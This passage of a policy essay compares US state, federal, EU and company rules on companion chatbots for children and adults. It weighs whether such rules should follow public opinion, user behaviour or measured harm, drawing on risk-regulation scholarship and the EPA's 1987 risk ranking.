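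From January 1, 2027, ChatGPT could not flatter the girl in their evening conversations, claim emotions, imply a personal relationship with her or present anything as its own opinion. Saying "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break the rule on opinions. If she mentioned on Monday that her grandmother had died, ChatGPT could not use that on Tuesday, because the law bars it from using personal or health information from earlier sessions. Read literally, the same clause could stop it from connecting a dark remark on Tuesday with one on Monday, which is how a company might spot a slow-building crisis.

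The widower could be affected too. A company can offer the banned features only after confirming by an approved method that the user is an adult, so if he declines to prove his age, he gets the version designed for children.

ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who said several of the ban's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations that may settle some of these questions.

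The table tests each rule on the girl or the widower, whichever it is meant to protect.

| Rule | Words that set its scope | Covers ChatGPT used for company? | Main harm it targets | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | "designed to simulate" a relationship | Probably not | Suicide and self-harm | People who confide in general assistants |
| California SB 243, 2025 | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Probably | Suicide, mistaking AI for a human, sexual content for minors | Adults, for the break reminders and limits on sexual content |
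| California Adam's Law, 2026 | Same as SB 243 | Probably | Physical, psychological and financial harm to children, among others | Adults whose age the company has determined |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, from 2027 | "simulates human conversation and interaction" | Yes | Self-harm, emotional dependency, sexual content | Users of exempt business or narrow-purpose bots |
| GUARD Act (not yet law) | "emotional disclosures from the user" | Unclear | Sexual content, self-harm and emotional manipulation of minors | Adults, once they have proved their age |
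| New York, 2026 | "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Yes | Manipulation, secrecy, self-harm and sexual content involving minors | Adults, once they have proved their age |

Most of the protections in these rules are for children. Of the 12 state laws in Tobey and colleagues' comparison, all but New York's and Rhode Island's imposed extra duties towards minors, and New York has since added some. This focus on minors matches parents' reluctance to accept AI as a child's main companion, but no document here traces it to a poll. The emphasis on teenagers' deaths explains the focus at least as well.

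### Parents, lobbyists and elections

Bereaved parents have been a visible influence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from the senator's office, notes that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves were watching. It attributes those deaths and injuries to chatbots, although courts have not settled most such claims.

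Companies have pushed in the other direction. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Lobbying could therefore also explain narrow definitions. A legislature might leave out ChatGPT because the public objects less to general-purpose chatbots or because their makers lobbied for the exemption, and the text of the law would be the same either way.

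A bill can change a lot after its supporters have made their case, as SB 243 did. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, while Common Sense Media, which also publishes surveys of young people's AI use, supported it. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced independent audits with self-reporting and exempted some smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some support as a result. Adam's Law brought back independent audits a year later.

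Elections are another possible route. Hochul signed New York's second law in the middle of her re-election campaign, and a popular cause helps a governor more in October of an election year. But LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that she also presented the law as building on the state's existing restrictions on addictive social media feeds, so New York might have passed much the same law even without an election.

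Critics think lawmakers are reacting to alarm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and urges them to avoid moral panic. She favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and blanket bans. The California committee could reply that it cited specific deaths and injuries, though a few terrible cases can prompt panic as easily as a sensible response. To show that public opinion drove the laws, researchers would need evidence such as internal campaign polling, or a link between how legislators voted and what their constituents thought.

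Congress is also considering rules that don't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a companion. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package in August that would require AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer family accounts. Parents could use these accounts to manage a child's use. The girl would be covered whichever kind of chatbot she talked to, if a parent set up the account. The package still faces a dispute with the House over how liable technology companies should be for harm to children.

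### Public consultations and Europe's AI Act

Governments can also ask for opinions directly. Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission held a public consultation that drew 1,215 responses from companies, researchers, public bodies and individuals. People chose whether to answer this consultation and the British one on copyright, so the results describe those with a strong interest in the subject.

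The AI Act bans certain practices, including AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. AI romance remains legal, and a companion app would break these rules only if it manipulated or exploited people in such ways. Essays and songs made with AI are also not banned, though many people object to them.

Ordinary users are more likely to notice the Act's transparency rules. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, a duty that the Congressional Research Service mentions in its briefing for American lawmakers. This addresses the risk of mistaking software for a person, but it doesn't help someone like the widower, who knows what ChatGPT is and talks to it anyway.

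Judging by the Rutgers results, American laws with similar requirements would probably be popular. But those results concern AI that evaluates people, so they are at best indirect evidence that the public wants a chatbot to keep announcing that it is a machine. The Congressional Research Service also warns that users may grow tired of such labels and ignore them, and cites researchers who think constant reminders could harm vulnerable people.

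### Rules that companies write

Companies can change their rules much faster than legislatures can change laws, and often do so under pressure. Character.AI capped under-18s' use at two hours a day, banned them from open-ended chats and began to phase out their access. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) links this to a wrongful-death lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy. Pressure also came from the US Federal Trade Commission, which demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots and children in September 2025. Character.AI's restrictions target harm to teenagers and don't cover adults, and a teenager who loses access can switch to a general-purpose chatbot.

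Pressure on X over Grok's sexualised images of real people worked faster, and the company restricted the feature within weeks. Of the cases here, this one most closely matches strong condemnation and serious harm with a new company rule, though the restriction did not cover the separate Grok app.

Music companies have to satisfy listeners as well as avoid scandal. Deezer paid for a survey in which many streaming users said they wanted to filter out AI music, and it has announced a setting that does this. Since the company also sells detection software, the poll could be marketing for a decision it had already made. Spotify has begun to label acts whose public identity is AI-made, but the label may miss human artists who release AI-made songs under their own names. These measures mainly address deception and do little for session musicians who lose work to software.

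Public opinion shaped rules most directly when OpenAI collected public input in 2025. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The link between opinion and rule is clearer here than when legislators cite polls on use, because OpenAI itself described how people's answers had led to changes.

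OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. The exercise covered model behaviour in general rather than a particular harm. Asking people how a chatbot should respond also reveals little about whether they think it is wrong to use one for company or coursework. The sample was 1,000 people, while more than 800 million were using ChatGPT each week by that October, so it might have included few of the small minority who rely on it for comfort. If 4% of participants used chatbots for companionship, as in Pew's survey of Americans, that would be only about 40 people.

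## Should rules follow what people say, what they do, or measured harm?

OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec in response to the views of about 1,000 people. It could instead have based its rules on how people already use ChatGPT, or forbidden only the replies it found to harm users. Lawmakers face the same choice, and the three approaches can lead to different rules. Most Americans would not allow AI tools to provide medical information, but many ask AI about their health anyway, and nobody knows whether the advice does more harm than good. A legislature that followed opinion would ban such advice, one that followed behaviour would allow it, and one that followed measured harm would first need a study of its effects.

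### Following what people say

In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) describes a long dispute over risk between "populists" and "technocrats". Populists hold that in a democracy the government should follow its citizens rather than a self-appointed elite. Technocrats, with whom Sunstein mostly sides, think it should follow the evidence and correct the public's mistakes.

One populist argument is about consent. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that responsibility for decisions about risk "must be shared with the American people", according to EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). Another is that opinion polls reach people who are harmed by a technology they don't use. An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators, or a student whose honest essay competes with a chatbot's, may be unable to show their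 objection through their own use of AI.

What people do can also be poor evidence of what they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to give up. Their cigarette consumption alone would suggest that they were happy to smoke. The paper argues that people's own statements should have "some standing" in judging what is good for them. Students who use AI because their classmates do, and would rather nobody did, are in a similar position.

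But the smokers were talking about their own smoking, while most respondents to a poll on whether strangers should be allowed a chatbot boyfriend have never had one. The smoking example is a good reason to listen to AI users who regret their own use, such as the chat-history donors who wanted to cut back, but a much weaker reason to defer to non-users about what users need.

Opinions also change when people learn how a rule will burden them. Sunstein borrows an example from Howard Margolis. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the danger was small, but turned against the work when it closed schools for weeks. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in 1987, told EPA Journal that the cities most in favour of environmental protection often strongly opposed emissions inspections for their own cars. YouGov did not tell its respondents what a ban on medical information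 would mean for someone who can't afford a doctor.

A populist can answer that the New York parents corrected themselves once they knew what they would have to give up, and no expert had to overrule them. Sunstein accepts a version of this, since he wants policy to consider people's values if they still hold them after reflection. For AI, polls would then need to describe what people would lose under a ban before asking whether they want one. Few of the polls on AI companions, schoolwork or art do this.

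### Following what people do

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. A man who pays for a companion app every month shows that it is worth at least its price to him, whatever he might tell a pollster. Most people who answer survey questions about AI companions can only imagine the benefit. A survey about AI-written books might well also have missed the gains that Reimers and Waldfogel inferred from readers' choices.

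Supporters of this approach also distrust prohibition because it can make use harder to see, as when teenagers blocked on school networks switched to their own devices. And they doubt that officials can know what people really want. Beshears and colleagues agree with the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman about this, and say they would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to pick one.

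Even so, the same four economists give the best reasons to distrust revealed preference. They argue that choices are a poor guide to people's interests when people passively accept a default, the options are complicated, people have little personal experience, sellers market heavily, or costs and benefits fall at different times. Defaults alone can make a large difference. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members. Reading the AI summary at the top of a search page is a similarly passive choice.

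The problem of timing applies most obviously to schoolwork. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who counts anything in the future at half its value, however far off it is. Suppose that writing an essay herself would cost a student 4 units of effort on Sunday and bring her 6 units of benefit in the exam afterwards. On Monday, both are in the future, so she halves both:

½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1

The result is positive, so she plans to write it. On Sunday the effort is immediate and only the benefit is still in the future:

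½ × 6 − 4 = −1

A student plans to do a piece of work herself, but on Sunday night she would rather not and gives it to a chatbot. Her plan and her behaviour are both real choices, and they contradict each other. Observing her behaviour can't settle which one a university should respect.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that people learn. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee in one month makes a person a third less likely to pay it the next. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to the choices of experienced people. This works for credit cards because late fees are prompt and clearly labeled. Someone who becomes slightly lonelier over a year of talking to a chatbot gets no such clear feedback. Their long use could mean that they have learned the app suits them or that they have come to depend on it. The two can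 look alike, as with the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the AI more while liking it less.

Beshears and colleagues conclude that governments should offer only advice that people are free to ignore, and only where the different ways of measuring people's interests agree. Where the measures conflict, "government should withdraw". Since what people say about AI often conflicts with what they do, this rule would leave many condemned uses of AI alone. But it was designed for choices that mainly affect the chooser, and a person's decision to make a fake nude doesn't show what the woman in the picture wants.

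### Following measured harm

The EPA once tried to find out what basing its priorities on harm would involve. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, wanted to know which environmental problems posed the greatest risks so that the agency could spend its limited money on them. About 75 EPA managers and experts spent some nine months producing the resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987).

Richard Morgenstern (1987), who ran the office responsible, explains the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. The staff divided the environmental problems the agency dealt with into 31 categories, from indoor radon to global warming. Four groups each ranked these by a different kind of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials or poor visibility. They considered only the risk that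 remained under existing controls and did not try to combine the four kinds. They deliberately left out the cost of reducing each risk, the benefits of the activities that caused it, and whether it was voluntary or fairly shared.

The rankings relied on judgement more than the staff had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The group had to guess whether the 30 were the worst of them or only a sample. The ecological group described its work as building a consensus and warned that visible problems might "float to the top" when data were scarce. It ranked 19 problems and gave up on ranking three others because it could not be reasonably certain about them.

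No problem was rated high on all four kinds of risk or low on all four. The table compares some of the results with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986, which covered public concern about 15 problems, and with Morgenstern's account of the agency's own efforts.

| Problem | Staff's view of the risk | Place in public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1st | High |
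| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium overall | 7th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecosystems | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th | Low |
| Global warming | Low for health, high for ecosystems | 15th | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. The law also shaped those priorities. The GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out that the agency's powers came from a dozen or so separate laws, which left it little freedom to compare one risk with another.

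Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, wrote in EPA Journal that the staff had added up harm across the country, while the public had asked what a hazard would do to someone exposed to it. This is the same as the difference between total harm and harm per user. The public knew that few people lived near toxic waste. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their own health.

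A ranking of harms still does not tell a government what to do. The agency's staff had not asked which risks it could reduce, or at what cost. Morgenstern thought the mismatch was "not necessarily inappropriate", since some risks were low only because the agency had worked hard on them. If it had moved its inspectors from rivers to indoor air, the rivers might have become dirty again. Harm from AI romance may likewise be low only because stigma keeps it rare.

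Morgenstern argued that the first money spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than extra money spent on a familiar one. If he was right, an AI regulator could probably do more by making OpenAI publish how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis than by writing a thirteenth state law about AI companions. The argument is plausible, but he admitted that his office had not done the analysis to support it.

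According to EPA Journal (1991), the agency's next head, William Reilly, had its Science Advisory Board review the ranking and used the resulting 1990 report, *Reducing Risk*, to start a national debate about whether science should set priorities. A note on Louisiana State University's law website says that EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), which contained the ranking, became "a cudgel" in the campaign to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protection. A company that wants fewer rules on its chatbot could use a table of average harms in much the same way.

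### The public's idea of risk

Technocrats think the EPA's priorities were wrong, and Sunstein cites Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) as an example of that view. Sunstein explains the public's errors by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which make news, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. Similarly, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide is far easier to remember than a small decline in algebra skills across thousands of classrooms.

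Sunstein took much of this evidence from Paul Slovic, who drew a different conclusion from it. Slovic says experts treat risk as the expected number of deaths, while the public also asks whether people chose the risk, whether they can control it, whether it falls on them fairly, whether it could be catastrophic and how much they dread it. In *The Psychology of risk*, he calls these "legitimate, value-laden issues" that belong in policy. He also argues that the experts' numbers depend on value judgments. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply in American mines, while deaths per worker rose slightly. Both figures are correct, but a mine owner and a union leader would choose different ones. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) argues that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed".

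Senator Joe Biden made a political version of this reply to Breyer in 1994, when the Senate was considering Breyer for the Supreme Court. Biden said Americans already knew that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactions do, and still feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

Sunstein doubts Slovic's interpretation of his own surveys. The researchers chose the qualities and asked people to rate each hazard on them, so someone who already feared pesticides could rate them as dreadful and uncontrollable for that reason alone. Eriksson and colleagues' ratings of AI uses have the same weakness. Some of Slovic's results are also hard to explain by consent or fairness. Smoking ranked ninth out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, although people choose both. Sunstein thinks respondents were more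 likely judging how many people each hazard kills, and often judging badly. Slovic maintains that ordinary people can estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but that their fears depend on other qualities. The two claims are partly compatible, since people could get the rough order of hazards right and still be badly wrong about the ones in the news.

Sunstein also complains that words such as "voluntary" hide differences of degree. He would ask instead whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. This test is useful for AI. A woman shown in a fake nude could not have known about it or avoided it, so populists and technocrats can agree that her case deserves the strictest rules. An adult who pays for a chatbot girlfriend can easily leave, at least before he becomes attached, so his consent counts against strict rules for him. People most often say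 that AI romance is unnatural, but unnaturalness is not among the qualities that Slovic defends. He does defend novelty, but a use stops being new after a few years.

Rules based on measured harm are only as reliable as the people who measure it, and experts have biases too. Slovic found that toxicologists in industry were much more optimistic about chemicals than those in universities or government. Much of the best evidence about chatbots comes from the companies that sell them, including OpenAI's counts of users in crisis.

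### Objections that no evidence would change

Many people who object to an AI use would object whatever its consequences. This is a problem for anyone who wants rules to follow harm, and for anyone who wants to treat polls as an early warning. If a person would give the same answer whether companion apps were harmless or deadly, that answer is not evidence either way. The objection can still matter, because it may be a moral judgement rather than a prediction.

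The psychologists who measured this stubbornness disagree about how much respect it deserves. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Michael Inzlicht complains of strong opinions that people "sometimes refuse to interrogate". Introducing her next essay, he writes that she agrees that a refusal to weigh consequences could be reasonable. She then asks whether it is reasonable for AI, and criticizes him freely.

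There is a good case that some moral limits should not depend on outcomes. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague, looks at it once and deletes it, and she never finds out. No survey or medical record will show any harm to her. Most people would still say that he wronged her, and would not change their minds if a study found that such pictures made men like him calmer at work. Someone who would accept the practice after a good enough study arguably misunderstands why it is wrong. The objection that pollution is wrong, and not merely dangerous, has the same structure. In EPA Journal, Terry Davies quoted the risk communication expert Peter Sandman as saying that Americans had almost reached a consensus on this view. Many EPA staff did not share it, because they had to decide which pollution to tackle first.

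But people have held the same kind of conviction about things that wrong nobody. Large majorities in many societies have condemned homosexuality and would not have been moved by evidence that it does no harm. The firmness of a conviction therefore doesn't show whether it is a sound moral limit or a prejudice. A better question is whether the objector can identify someone who is wronged. The fake nude wrongs the woman in it. AI art might wrong the illustrators whose pictures were used to train the software without their permission. It is much harder to say who is wronged by an adult's romance with a chatbot, unless the company deceives him.

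This suggests giving an objection different weight for different purposes. Nobody needs evidence to refuse an AI companion for themselves, and a school or a choir may reasonably refuse AI-written work because its members care about doing the work. To forbid strangers a use, an objector should have to name a victim or point to a harm. This doesn't justify ignoring people who can't do either. In a democracy they vote like everyone else, and AI companies already have lobbyists, while many critics have little beyond their refusal to bargain. The objectors aren't simply uninformed, either. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants familiar with AI ethics were less accepting of the systems they judged.

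### A rule for children who use chatbots for company

A legislature writing a rule about under-18s who use chatbots for companionship has to decide whether to forbid that use, which chatbots to cover, and what companies must do when a child is in danger.

A rule that followed expressed attitudes would begin with parents. Most parents told YouGov that they would definitely not let AI be their child's main friend. A legislature could respond by banning companion products for minors, as the GUARD Act would. But the parents were speaking about their own children, so letting each parent decide would match their answers better than a ban. Either rule would miss children whose parents know nothing about their conversations. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would also miss the many teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. A poll of parents leaves out children's views.

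If the legislature followed behaviour, it would keep such chatbots legal, because many children already tell AI about their feelings and a ban might push them towards apps with fewer safeguards. It might require protective settings by default, which parents could change. Behaviour is a weaker guide for children, because nearly every warning sign on Beshears and colleagues' list applies to a 14-year-old: little experience, heavy marketing, settings that someone else chose, and harms that may appear years later. Beshears and colleagues do say that the government should respect a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but a child learns within seconds whether she likes a flavour.

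Rules based on measured harm would cover what chatbots do, whatever their makers call them. Every chatbot that children use would have to recognise signs of suicidal intent and respond safely, and companies would have to let independent researchers check how often they fail. The legislature would have little basis for going further, since the main trials of companion chatbots recruited adults or university students. But if companion apps caused a few extra deaths per million teenage users, most studies would miss them, and a government that waited for proof would do nothing to prevent them.

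| Rule follows | What it would require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed attitudes | A ban on companion products for minors, or a parent's permission | Children who confide in general chatbots, and children's own views |
| Behaviour | Legal access, with protective settings by default | Children who want to stop but can't, and harms that appear slowly |
| Measured harm | Safe crisis responses on every chatbot, with outside checks | Rare deaths that studies are too small to detect, and parents' wish to decide |

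The disagreement between Sunstein and Slovic matters least when the people at risk are children. Slovic asks whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than one an adult knowingly accepts, and clearly thinks policy should consider the question. Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that mainly threaten children. Either position would justify acting on weaker evidence to protect a 14-year-old than a 40-year-old, even if both faced the same chance of harm.

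All three approaches could support the duty to respond safely in a crisis, because it protects children without taking away something they use or overriding their parents. However, software that monitors for danger will also flag children who are safe, and someone may then read their private messages. A ban on friendly or flattering chatbots is harder to justify on present evidence, since Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer AI did no measurable harm to adults' emotional health. But American states have begun to impose different limits at different times, so researchers could compare teenagers in states that restrict such features with similar teenagers elsewhere. They would need to agree in advance on what to measure, because loneliness, hospital visits and parents' satisfaction could easily lead to different conclusions.
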